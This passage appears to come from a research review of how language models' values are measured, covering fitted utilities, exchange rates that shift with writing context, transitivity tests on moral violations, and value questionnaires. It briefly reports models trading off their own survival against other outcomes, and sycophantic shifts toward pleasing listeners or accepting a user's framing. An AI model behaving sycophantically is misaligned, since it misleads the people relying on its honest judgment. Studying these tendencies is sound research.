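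A rate of ten to one can come from indifference to numbers as well as from a strong preference between countries. In the example, the rate is e raised to the power of the gap between the curves divided by their slope. If the slope were 0.2 instead of 0.5, a gap of just 0.46 would give a rate of ten. With variances of 0.5, a model with those curves would choose the Japanese life only 68 percent of the time when the numbers were equal, and its choices would hardly change with the number of people at stake. Forced choices between kidney patients exaggerated small differences in the same way. A direct check would be to offer a model one life in Japan against five, ten and twenty in the United States, and see where its choice changes.

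Mazeika and colleagues measured one trade-off in roughly this way. They asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a larger or smaller sum after 1 to 60 months, and varied the delayed sum to estimate the amount at which each model was indifferent. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which each extra month of waiting matters less the longer the delay already is. Some models gave answers too inconsistent to form a curve, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

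### Training a model on a simulated assembly's preferences

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizen assembly. A citizen assembly is a group of people chosen at random to represent the public. For each question, Llama-3.3-70B simulated six citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data and a randomly assigned political party. They trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose each outcome with the same probability as the six simulated citizens. A second term in the training objective kept the model's internal processing of ordinary text close to what it had been before.

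The dataset contained 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes. Training raised the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 to 90.6 percent of the test questions. The model's political preferences also moved away from the left-leaning cluster where most models fall.

This is good evidence that training can change many preferences together. The model had not seen the test questions, so it must have learned more than a list of answers. But the researchers split the data by question, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so nearly every test question paired two outcomes the model had seen in training. A model could do well by learning a new score for each outcome, without learning how the score should change if a policy cost twice as much or saved half as many people. Mazeika and colleagues report agreement, political position and how often the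 model chose its highest-utility option in open questions (which fell from 36.6 to 30.0 percent), but they don't report exchange rates.

The target also reflects how one language model portrays Americans. The prompt instructed the model not to assume far-left views when playing a Democratic citizen, and not to assume moderate views when playing a Republican one, which probably pushed the assembly to the right. The fall in political bias therefore depends partly on the wording of the prompt.

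### The same choices in a news article or a Reddit post

Most people who use a language model give it a task, such as writing an essay, and any choice between values comes up during that task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether fitted utilities stay the same across such tasks. They either gave a model only the comparison or told it that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The model could reason in that format for up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before it chose.

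The researchers picked 50 outcomes concerning human life in seven regions, money, animals, the power of AI systems, the model's own survival, and world events. They asked each model to choose between the outcomes in all 1,225 pairs twenty times in each context, half the time with the options swapped, for a total of 122,500 choices per model. A companion experiment asked the models to compare 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes" and democracy. Across both experiments, five models made over 1.2 million choices. Two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, had also been in the 2025 study, but GPT-4o was not among the five.

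The order of outcomes was broadly similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8 percent of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts. For example, in six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping an AI from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one death when it wrote a school essay. It did so in two regions when it wrote a vlog script, and in none in the other contexts.

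To measure exchange rates, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. This gave five ratios for each pair of outcomes, one per context, and they divided the largest by the smallest. The median result across pairs was 2.47, averaged over the five models.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Median shift in exchange rate | Shift exceeded by a tenth of pairs |
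|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 1.69-fold | 20.75-fold |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60% | 2.15-fold | 5.40-fold |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 2.33-fold | 21.64-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49-fold | 36.73-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68-fold | 25.41-fold |

The very large shifts in the last column probably arise when one outcome has a utility close to zero, because dividing by a number that small makes the ratio unstable. The median is a better guide, but it is still based on the two most extreme of five contexts. The typical shift between two contexts was 1.55-fold. Estimation error alone would push this figure above 1, so we would need to know how much the ratios vary between repeated runs in the same context.

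These ratios also differ from the exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues, which count units of a good. Trhlik and colleagues report a median shift of 1.89-fold between money and human life, and conclude that the monetary value of a life can nearly double. That follows only if utility is proportional to money. Suppose instead that utility rises with the logarithm of the sum, so that $1 million has a utility of 2 and $100 million has a utility of 3. If a life has a utility of 2 in one context and 3 in another, the ratio of its utility to that of $1 million shifts only 1.5-fold, but the sum that matches a life rises from $1 million to $100 million. The shift in dollars could therefore be far larger than the published figure.

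Much of the effect may depend on letting the model reason. When Qwen3-30B had to answer immediately, as models did in the 2025 study, its median shift fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold. In the comparisons of countries, however, Llama-3.3-70B's preferences differed between contexts more often without reasoning than with it.

### Why paraphrase tests had missed this

Mazeika and colleagues checked the utilities they fitted by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rewording the question and changing the labels of the options. They also put long software engineering logs before the question. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. But in every version the model is still only asked to state a preference. Even with the logs, the choice is not part of the engineering task.

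Trhlik and colleagues directly compared the effects of rewording the prompt and changing the context, but only for Llama-3.3-70B and only on the country questions. Rewording the prompt changed the model's choices significantly in 3 of 30 tests, where chance alone would produce one or two. Changing the context did so in 22 of 60 tests.

The earlier checks also relied on the overall correlation between utilities, which hardly changes when exchange rates shift. Suppose 500 utilities have a standard deviation of 1.5, and a new context shifts each one at random with a standard deviation of 0.3. The old and new utilities would still correlate at about 0.98. Yet the utility gap between two outcomes would typically change by 0.42, which on log curves with a slope of 0.5 would multiply or divide their exchange rate by 2.3. Even a test with varied contexts would therefore have looked reassuring if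 the researchers had reported only the overall correlation.

### Making an outcome better step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, kept the bare question and varied the outcomes. From the list used by Mazeika and colleagues, they selected outcomes with a property that could vary in quality, leaving out those that could vary only in number, such as sums of money. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. Its instructions gave the example of a generator that ranges from poor to excellent.

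The researchers call each set of seven versions a ladder, and they used another model, GPT-5.5, to check the ladders. It compared the versions in pairs, looked for steps that were not clear improvements, and ranked all seven without being given the intended order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed. The researchers then had each model under study compare every version in those 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements. They asked each question ten times with the version first and ten times with the statement first, for a total of about 420,000 questions per model.

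If a model prefers a mediocre generator to some other outcome, it should also prefer an excellent generator to that outcome. As the generator improves, the share of times the model chooses it over a fixed alternative should never fall. Similarly, in the honesty example, if the harm stays fixed and the gain in honesty grows, a judge who gives honesty a positive weight must not become less willing to accept the act. A chooser who fails this test has no consistent weight, but the test doesn't measure the weight of one who passes.

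Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 percent of the seven-step curves never fell. The best result was 80.1 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When shown two versions from the same ladder side by side, however, the models picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. This ability did not reliably carry over when they compared each version with something else.

The researchers tested six models both with and without reasoning. The table shows the percentage of curves that never fell.

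| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning helped five of the six models. Size did not help consistently, since GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. This conflicts with the claim that coherence grows with scale, although developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Models also did better on outcomes about life and species than on those about personal freedom or religion. But these categories had four, three and one ladders respectively, so the differences may be due more to the particular ladders than to the values.

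The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. A curve fails if one answer in twenty changes the wrong way at any of its six steps. If each step had an independent 8 percent chance of a dip, about 60 percent of curves would pass, which is close to the average result. The models still responded to the improvements. On about 95 percent of ladders, knowing which version a question contained helped predict held-out choices.

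Some dips are compatible with a single Thurstonian utility function. Suppose the fixed statement has a mean utility of 0. If the fourth version has a mean of 1 and the denominator in the formula is 0.5, the model chooses it 98 percent of the time. If the fifth version has a higher mean of 1.2 but more noise, so that the denominator is 1, the figure drops to 88 percent. But more noise can't make the model choose a version less than half the time if its mean is higher than the fixed statement's. So a curve that falls from above 50 percent to below it is much stronger evidence of incoherence than a smaller dip. Ajayi and colleagues do not count these cases separately, but they report that models mostly choose decisively, so many of the dips are probably large.

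The test can also overstate how well a model does. A model that rejected every version would pass, because its curve would be flat at zero. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curve was nearly flat, so part of its score may come from responding weakly to the improvements.

These results do not directly undermine the log curves, which concern numbers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also fits Thurstonian utilities, and it checks them against the number of people or animals saved. A model might respond consistently to the difference between ten lives and a hundred but not to the difference between a poor generator and an excellent one. That would still be a serious limitation for moral judgment, since everyday dilemmas are seldom expressed in numbers.

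### Weights on honesty and kindness in polite speech

Utility Engineering gives each outcome a score but doesn't identify which values the score comes from. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts instead with named values, using a model that psychologists developed to explain white lies and tactful understatement. In its task, somebody has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt gives the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the language model chooses among eight replies, such as "not amazing".

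The psychological model assumes that a speaker scores each reply by

U = w₁·(information) + w₂·(kindness) + w₃·(appearance)

and chooses replies with probability proportional to exp(α·U), where a higher α means more consistent choices. Information is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the true rating. Kindness is the rating the listener can expect after hearing the reply. Appearance is how well the reply conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants others to see. The balance itself is a number φ between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning that the speaker wants to seem purely informative.

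Kindness is measured in stars, so the ratio of the weights gives an exchange rate between information and kindness. If w₁ were 0.6 and w₂ were 0.2, one unit of information would be worth three stars. A reply that provides one unit of information makes the true rating about 2.7 times as probable to the listener. Murthy and colleagues first asked each language model which replies were literally true of which ratings. They then estimated the weights and φ from how often the model chose each reply at each true rating.

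They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. With a small reasoning budget, φ rose by 0.23 on average, so the models aimed to seem more informative. Prompting the models to be informative or to make the listener feel good shifted their weights in the expected direction, and more sharply than the same instructions shifted people's. When prompted to make the listener feel good, the models gave less weight to information and more to appearance, which the researchers see as a sign of sycophancy.

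Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights while they trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on human or AI feedback. The weights moved most in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasized truthfulness produced a higher weight on information than feedback that emphasized harmlessness, but the gap between Qwen and Llama persisted whichever feedback they received. These results show how training changed the trade-off itself, a question the citizen assembly experiment left open.

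Interpreting the weights depends on having the right list of values, because the fitting procedure would return three weights even for a model that chose replies on some other basis. On held-out choices, the fitted weights gave predictions with half the error of random weights (0.03 against 0.06). This is encouraging, but a comparison with a rival model that uses different values would be a stronger test. The results also cover only one kind of conversation, and the weights might differ if the listener were asking about a medical diagnosis instead of a cake.

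### One noisy utility function or several

All these results could mean that a model has a single utility function and its answers vary around it at random, or that it has a family of utility functions and the context determines which one it uses. Low rates of cycles under one prompt don't distinguish these readings, because each member of a family may be perfectly coherent. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes x, y, z in a news article, y, z, x in a school essay and z, x, y in a vlog. It never produces a cycle within a context, but if we pool the contexts, it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, each two thirds of the time. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) makes the related mathematical point that an average over several Thurstonian choosers need not follow the Thurstonian formula.

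The evidence supports a family of functions over a single one, at least when models reason within a task. All five models in the study by Trhlik and colleagues placed countries of the Global South relatively higher in vlog scripts and those of the Global North relatively higher with no task, and random variation would not push different models in the same direction. The weights in polite speech also changed with the speaker's goal. A single function can still explain the broad order, which barely changed, and perhaps most of Qwen's choices when it answered immediately.

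Trhlik and colleagues say they cannot rule out a third possibility, that a model might keep the same preferences but write what the writer of such a text would be expected to choose. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked being in debt higher in Reddit posts than it did elsewhere, which looks more like a feature of the genre than a preference for debt. Even if a model does have a family of utility functions, that need not be irrational, since people also weigh harm differently in different settings.

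An experiment could separate these explanations by offering a model two goods in many quantities within each context and estimating exchange rates from the points where its choices change. Repeated runs and paraphrases in the same context would show how much the rates vary by chance. If the model has one noisy utility function, the rates should differ no more between contexts than between runs, and a single set of utilities should predict held-out choices as well as separate sets for each context do. If it has a family of functions, the differences between contexts should remain however many answers the researchers collect.

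To check whether the model is only writing in character, the researchers could have it act on its choices, for instance by dividing a budget while it drafts the article. If its exchange rates then returned to those it shows without a task, the context probably changed what it wrote rather than what it prefers. If they did not, the researchers could test whether a few weights, such as those for information and kindness, predict the rates in a context left out of the fitting. Weights that did so would describe how the model makes trade-offs, even though no single exchange rate does.

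## Testing whether a model's moral choices form a ranking

Value weights and exchange rates both assume that a chooser can put the options in order. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this with moral violations, such as cheating in a marathon or throwing rocks at cows. The models' choices often formed a ranking, but the ranking usually changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two options in each question.

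### What a cycle rules out

Suppose an AI system compares three military strikes that differ only in their side effects. Strike A would make civilians watch soldiers die, B would destroy an ally's tank, and C would destroy a religious site. The system judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Such a cycle can't come from comparing fixed scores for wrongness, because A would have to score higher than itself. This is true whatever weights produce the scores, and even if the system gives a good reason for each separate choice.

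Transitive choices don't show that a model is weighing moral considerations. A model that always picked the longer description would also choose transitively, because lengths can be ordered. A ranking also doesn't show how large the differences are. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same order as scores of 100, 2 and 1, but two strikes like B would outweigh one like A only under the first set. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) likewise points out that a transitive order does not determine dollar amounts.

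A model may weigh moral values even if its choices can't be ranked, so Wasson and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that nobody has grounds to say that such a model does. Suppose three acts damage honesty, loyalty and fairness by (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3), and someone compares them in pairs, condemning whichever act does more damage to at least two of the three values. The first act is then worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first. This person considers every value and follows a fixed rule, but their judgments still form a cycle. A cycle rules out the kind of weighing that utility models and exchange rates assume, in which each option gets its own score.

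### Seven violations in twenty-one pairs

The study uses seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers took one-sentence descriptions of somebody violating each principle from a collection that people had rated for wrongness. They sorted the descriptions into six levels of severity, with one violation of each principle at every level, which gives 21 pairs per level. For each pair, the model answered "1" or "2" to say which situation was morally worse, then answered again with the order swapped.

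They tested Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning turned off. Instead of collecting repeated answers, they read off the probability that the model gave to "1" and to "2" as the first token of its reply. Five models, six levels and two presentation orders make 60 choice sets, each with 21 probabilities. The researchers checked every set against three statistical models of a transitive chooser:

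- Under the weak utility model, a single ranking exists such that the chooser picks the higher-ranked violation in every pair at least half the time.
- The high certainty model raises this requirement to 90 percent.
- Under the general random utility model, the chooser has several complete rankings and draws one of them at random for each question.

The random utility model allows more variety, but it rules out some choices that the weak utility model permits. Suppose a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, but judges A worse than C only half the time. It satisfies the weak utility model. But if it were drawing from several rankings, every one of them would have to rank A as worse than B and B as worse than C. Each would therefore rank A as worse than C, and the model would always judge A worse than C.

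### How many sets passed

The table shows how many of each model's 12 choice sets satisfied each statistical model.

| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The choices were far from random. There are about 2.1 million ways to answer 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them (0.24 percent) form a ranking, so random answers would almost never pass the weak utility test. The test is also strict, since seven violations form 35 triples and a cycle in any one of them makes the whole set fail. The study lists 39 cycling triples out of 2,100, or 1.9 percent, whereas random answers would produce 25 percent. Most of the 24 sets that failed were therefore close to a ranking.

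GPT-5.2 was the only model that often ranked the violations decisively. Half of its sets met the 90 percent standard, compared with 2 of the 48 sets from the other models. Its two failures were both at the second level of severity and involved the same three violations: a staff member talking over the mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying he would never buy an American product. DeepSeek V3.2 also cycled on these three in both presentation orders. A habit of favoring one position is unlikely to explain a cycle that appears in both orders.

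### The same choices in reverse order

Swapping the order of the situations should not affect which one is worse. But the swap changed the ranking, or the triples that violated transitivity, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In two of the other four, only the cycle just described stayed the same. Only GPT-5.2 at the third and fourth severity levels gave the same ranking both times.

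This count treats small and large changes alike. At the first level, GPT-5.2 only exchanged authority and sanctity, which were adjacent in its ranking. Grok's ranking at the fourth level nearly reversed. In the original order, the worst violation was swerving to run over a squirrel, followed by eating a pizza off a dead body, and the mildest was a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for a rival team. After the swap, the worst was cancelling a blind date at the sight of the woman. The bake sale came third, the squirrel sixth and the dead body last.

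A ranking inverts like this when a model keeps giving the same number after the situations are swapped. Such answers can still pass a transitivity test. If the seven situations always appeared in the same relative order, a model that answered "1" every time would satisfy all three statistical models, because its choices would reproduce that order. Grok's one decisive ranking is suspicious for this reason. It came from the swapped questions at the highest level of severity, and it put an ambassador's joke about the stupidity of Americans at the top and a man who keeps his wife from leaving home at the bottom. In the original order, the man's behavior had ranked worst of the seven.

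### How averaging can create a ranking

Researchers who study moral judgment often average answers over cases and presentation orders. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, every model except Llama 4 passed the weak utility and random utility tests. Gemini passed even though none of its 12 separate sets had passed the random utility test. The four models that passed all ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini had identical rankings.

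The table gives a small example of how this can happen. Each number is the probability that a model judges the act named first to be worse.

| Answers | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First presentation order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Cycle |
| Second presentation order | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Cycle in the other direction |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A, then B, then C |

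In the first row, the model usually judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. These answers don't form a ranking, and no mixture of rankings could produce them, because if A is worse than B in 90 percent of draws and B is worse than C in 90 percent, A must be worse than C in at least 80 percent. The second row also fails both tests. The average of the two, in the last row, forms a perfect ranking that describes neither set of answers. It also passes the random utility test, since a chooser who used the ranking A, B, C 30 percent of the time and otherwise picked a ranking at random would give exactly these figures.

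Averaging can also make choices fit a ranking less well. Llama 4's separate sets each contained at most five cycling triples, but their average contained eleven. On the random utility test, averaging can hide a failure but can't create one, because the average of sets that pass always passes.

The averaged rankings of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of the rankings from their separate sets. According to the paper's text, the same is true of GPT-5.2, but the detailed results show a match at the fourth level of severity in both presentation orders. With 5,040 possible rankings, the lack of a match isn't serious by itself. DeepSeek's averaged ranking is a fair summary because it differs from one of its actual rankings only in the order of two adjacent items. Gemini's is much more misleading because, at the fourth and fifth levels, physical care came first in one presentation order and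 last in the other, so two nearly opposite rankings partly cancel out in the average.

It is also doubtful that the averaged rankings reflect moral principles. At every level, people rated the physical-care violation as more serious than the loyalty violation, so a model that ranked only by seriousness would also put physical care above loyalty. Five of the six physical-care violations concern cruelty to animals, so they are a poor guide to how a model ranks injuries to people. These problems do not affect the transitivity tests, which check only whether seven situations can be put in order.

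### Low cycle rates elsewhere

Mazeika and colleagues reported cycles in less than 1 percent of triples for the largest models. They averaged over the two presentation orders before counting, which may have removed some cycles. Counting cycles separately for each order in their data would test this inference.

Two other differences could explain much of the contrast without any averaging effect. The first is the unit of scoring. If 1 percent of triples formed cycles, independently of each other, only about 70 percent of seven-option sets would pass the weak utility test, so the 60 percent pass rate for moral violations is less of a departure than it first appears. The second is how much the options differ. Mazeika and colleagues used widely varied outcomes, while Wasson and colleagues chose violations of about equal seriousness for each level. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*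 notes that people's intransitive choices are concentrated among options of nearly equal value, and the same may be true of models.

Mazeika and colleagues have evidence that a model that picks "A" in both orders is indifferent between the options. GPT-4o did this when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices. This evidence is persuasive for options the model values about equally. But if the same explanation applies to Grok's inverted ranking, Grok was indifferent between most of the violations at that level, and neither ranking reflected a moral preference.

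*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) takes the opposite view, that intransitive choices are incoherent even if they come from a preference for options listed in a certain position. Across 20 models, it found fewer cycles in the more capable models and more cycles in those with a strong position bias. On one of its two sets of questions, the link with capability was no longer statistically significant when the most biased models were excluded.

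Averaging over prompts can't explain every inconsistency. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, including choosing which of two Moral Machine characters to sacrifice. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers also tested for a broader kind of inconsistency, in which a model picks A over C less often than it picks A over B or B over C. They found more of it than a single noisy ranking would produce, even when the wording and presentation order stayed the same.

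The models showed the same inconsistency when they judged which of two US cities has more people. Cities have a true order by population, and a model may have information about that order but compare cities unreliably. Intransitive moral choices could have the same cause, in which case they would be evidence of unreliable comparisons rather than missing values.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model combines several rankings, each internally consistent. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted held-out choices better than one with a single ranking. On the Moral Machine characters, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, but it took the equivalent of nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B and about two and a half for the human data. In the moral violations study, only 13 of 60 sets were consistent with a mixture of rankings, but that test required the mixture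 to reproduce all 21 probabilities almost exactly. A mixture can fit imperfectly and still predict choices better than a single ranking.

### People and reasoning models

People seem to do better than models on these tests. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), Regenwetter and colleagues tested the moral choices of 28 people, and both the weak utility and the random utility models fit everyone's data. A version that allowed only a few errors fit poorly. People's choices were transitive but not very decisive, which is nearly the reverse of GPT-5.2, whose sets met the 90 percent standard more often than they fit a mixture of rankings.

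The comparison is probably unfair to the models. Researchers must estimate a person's choice probabilities from a limited number of answers, so their tests allow for chance. They can read a language model's probabilities directly, and they count even a tiny violation as a failure. Wasson and colleagues also list the human study among those that pool responses. On pooled data, four of the five models passed the two tests that all 28 people passed. These results therefore can't show that people's moral choices are more orderly than the models'.

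Reading the first token also has the drawback of recording an answer before the model has reasoned. It excluded Claude models too, because they do not make these probabilities available. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models that reason before answering comply more often with the basic rules of rational choice, including transitivity. The paper mainly studied economic decisions, so reasoning may not help as much with moral violations, and reasoning did not make verdicts stable on the Reddit dilemmas. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group as the moral study, found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 generally chose transitively on non-moral questions. Moral content may make ranking harder, but the two studies used different models, so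 comparing them can't show whether it does.

### Training a model to be consistent

Developers could try to train a model so that the order of the options doesn't change its verdict. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) did this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* as a side effect of rewarding good moral arguments. They collected 156 conflicts between two duties from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and used a logic program to confirm that no action could fulfil both duties. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each conflict from the perspective of an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and the training rewarded the winners. If the preferred argument changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

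The researchers then tested the model on 680 ambiguous moral scenarios. Reversing the options changed its verdict in 14.3 percent of them before training and 6.6 percent after. On 1,391 posts from people seeking advice, however, the share of replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem rose from 5.2 to 7.5 percent. The model sided with the storyteller about as often as before (44.0 percent, down from 45.3). Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

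The framing figures depend heavily on which model scores the replies. The model scored its own replies, but when a larger model scored them, the rates were 54.3 and 58.6 percent. The rate increased under both sets of scores, so the increase is more trustworthy than the exact rates. The researchers trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once, but two variations of the method also reduced reversals without reducing the tendency to side with the narrator.

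Training made the answers more categorical, with more "must" and "should" and fewer concessions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict uses the most available premise, which is the one the user supplied. Consistent with this explanation, they also found that four chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced reversals to 2.1 percent but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0 percent. A model could therefore do better on the reversal part of the transitivity study while becoming easier for a user to lead.

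The training also gave the model no information about how much each duty should count. The logic program treats both duties as absolute, so it can confirm that they conflict but can't represent one as more important than the other. The researchers propose giving the duties weights, which somebody would still have to supply, so that the program could represent, for example, that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise.

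## Value priorities in questionnaires and in conflicts

The transitivity tests compared specific acts, such as cheating in a marathon. Psychologists also study broader priorities, such as whether a person puts security above independence, and often measure them with questionnaires. A questionnaire usually covers one value at a time, so a respondent can rate every value highly. In a conflict, supporting one value means giving up some of another. Researchers have tested language models with questionnaires, value conflicts, sorting tasks and clinical cases, and the priorities they find depend heavily on the method.

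### The same values, rated and then in conflict

The Portrait Values Questionnaire consists of 40 short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be rich or someone who cares for nature. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 to 6. The descriptions cover ten basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them in a circle with conflicting values opposite each other.

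Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave this questionnaire to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They then designed three scenarios for each of 12 pairs of opposing values and had GPT-4o write five versions of each scenario. In one scenario, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse, which sets achievement against benevolence. Each model wrote what the person should do and why. GPT-4o then gave each answer a score from 1 to 6 for each of the two values, based on how closely the answer's author resembled someone guided by that value.

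Some models give higher scores than others, so the researchers measured each value's standing relative to the other nine. If S(v) is the average score for value v and M is the average over all ten values, the shift is

ΔP(v) = (S(v) − M in conflicts) − (S(v) − M in the questionnaire).

Suppose benevolence scores 5.5 in the questionnaire, where the ten values average 4, and 5 in the conflicts, where they average 3. Its standing relative to the average rises from 1.5 to 2, a shift of +0.5, even though its own score falls. The table shows the values with the clearest shifts.

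| Value | What it covers | Average shift | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
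| Conformity | Restraint and respect for social expectations | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

A value can fall and still rank highly. In the conflicts, universalism ranked first for Qwen3-Max and second for GPT-5.2.

Zhang and colleagues describe the pattern as a move from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities. A simpler explanation is that the models answered different questions in the two settings. For the questionnaire, the researchers told the models to compare each portrait with the guidelines they were trained to follow. A chatbot could reasonably describe itself as rule-following and polite, which are conformity items, but not as devout, which is a tradition item. For the conflicts, the researchers asked what other people should do, and a model without a religion may still advise someone to respect their family's customs. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask the models in both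 settings what a person should value.

The conflicts also don't link all ten values. Power and achievement are paired only with benevolence and universalism, and the other six values only with one another. No scenario sets security against universalism, so their relative ranks depend entirely on GPT-4o applying its scale the same way to both. The stakes are also fixed. Most people would stop for a rival having a heart attack, so a model's choice to do so is little evidence of how much achievement it would give up for a smaller kindness.

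In a further test, the researchers told the models in a prompt that any delay would cause total systemic failure and that they had to make a binding choice between two named values. In all ten models, security rose (by 0.58 on average) and hedonism fell (by 0.47). Tradition, which had gained most in the ordinary conflicts, fell by 0.54. Three versions of the prompt with different degrees of urgency produced similar shifts in Qwen3-Max. But a warning of systemic failure is itself a reason to favor security, so the models may have been responding to higher stakes rather than changing their priorities.

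How the models judged a value in the abstract did not always match the priority they gave it under pressure. When asked to assess a criticism of self-direction, all ten remained neutral or favorable towards self-direction on average, but most gave it a lower priority under pressure. All ten accepted the criticism of achievement, but nine gave achievement a higher priority under pressure.

All these results depend on GPT-4o's scores. On a sample of 150 answers, the scores correlated with three students' ratings about as well as the students' ratings correlated with one another (0.75 against 0.76). But correlation ignores constant differences in level, and the shift is such a difference. If GPT-4o consistently scored conformity lower in long advice than in short self-descriptions, conformity would appear to fall even if nothing else had changed.

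### Sorting 140 moral statements

Researchers can also force respondents to rank values without telling them a story. In a Q-sort, a respondent arranges statements in columns of fixed size. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used 140 moral statements and nine columns, scored from −4 for the lowest priority to +4 for the highest. Only eight statements fit in the top column and 28 in the middle one, so a respondent who moves one statement up has to move another down.

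Thirty-five people from 22 countries completed the sort. The researchers used factor analysis to group people with similar sorts and found three viewpoints, which they named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). For each viewpoint they calculated an idealized sort of all 140 statements, and they used these three sorts as the human reference.

Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families ranked the same statements, and the researchers assigned the ranks to columns of the same sizes. Each model did this ten times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random its output is, for a total of 240 sorts.

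The models' sorts matched the human reference weakly. On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, the best results at temperature 0 were 0.372 for GPT-5.1 and 0.371 for DeepSeek-V3, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.065. The method rotates the model's arrangement of the statements to fit the human one as closely as possible, so even an unrelated arrangement would typically score about 0.1.

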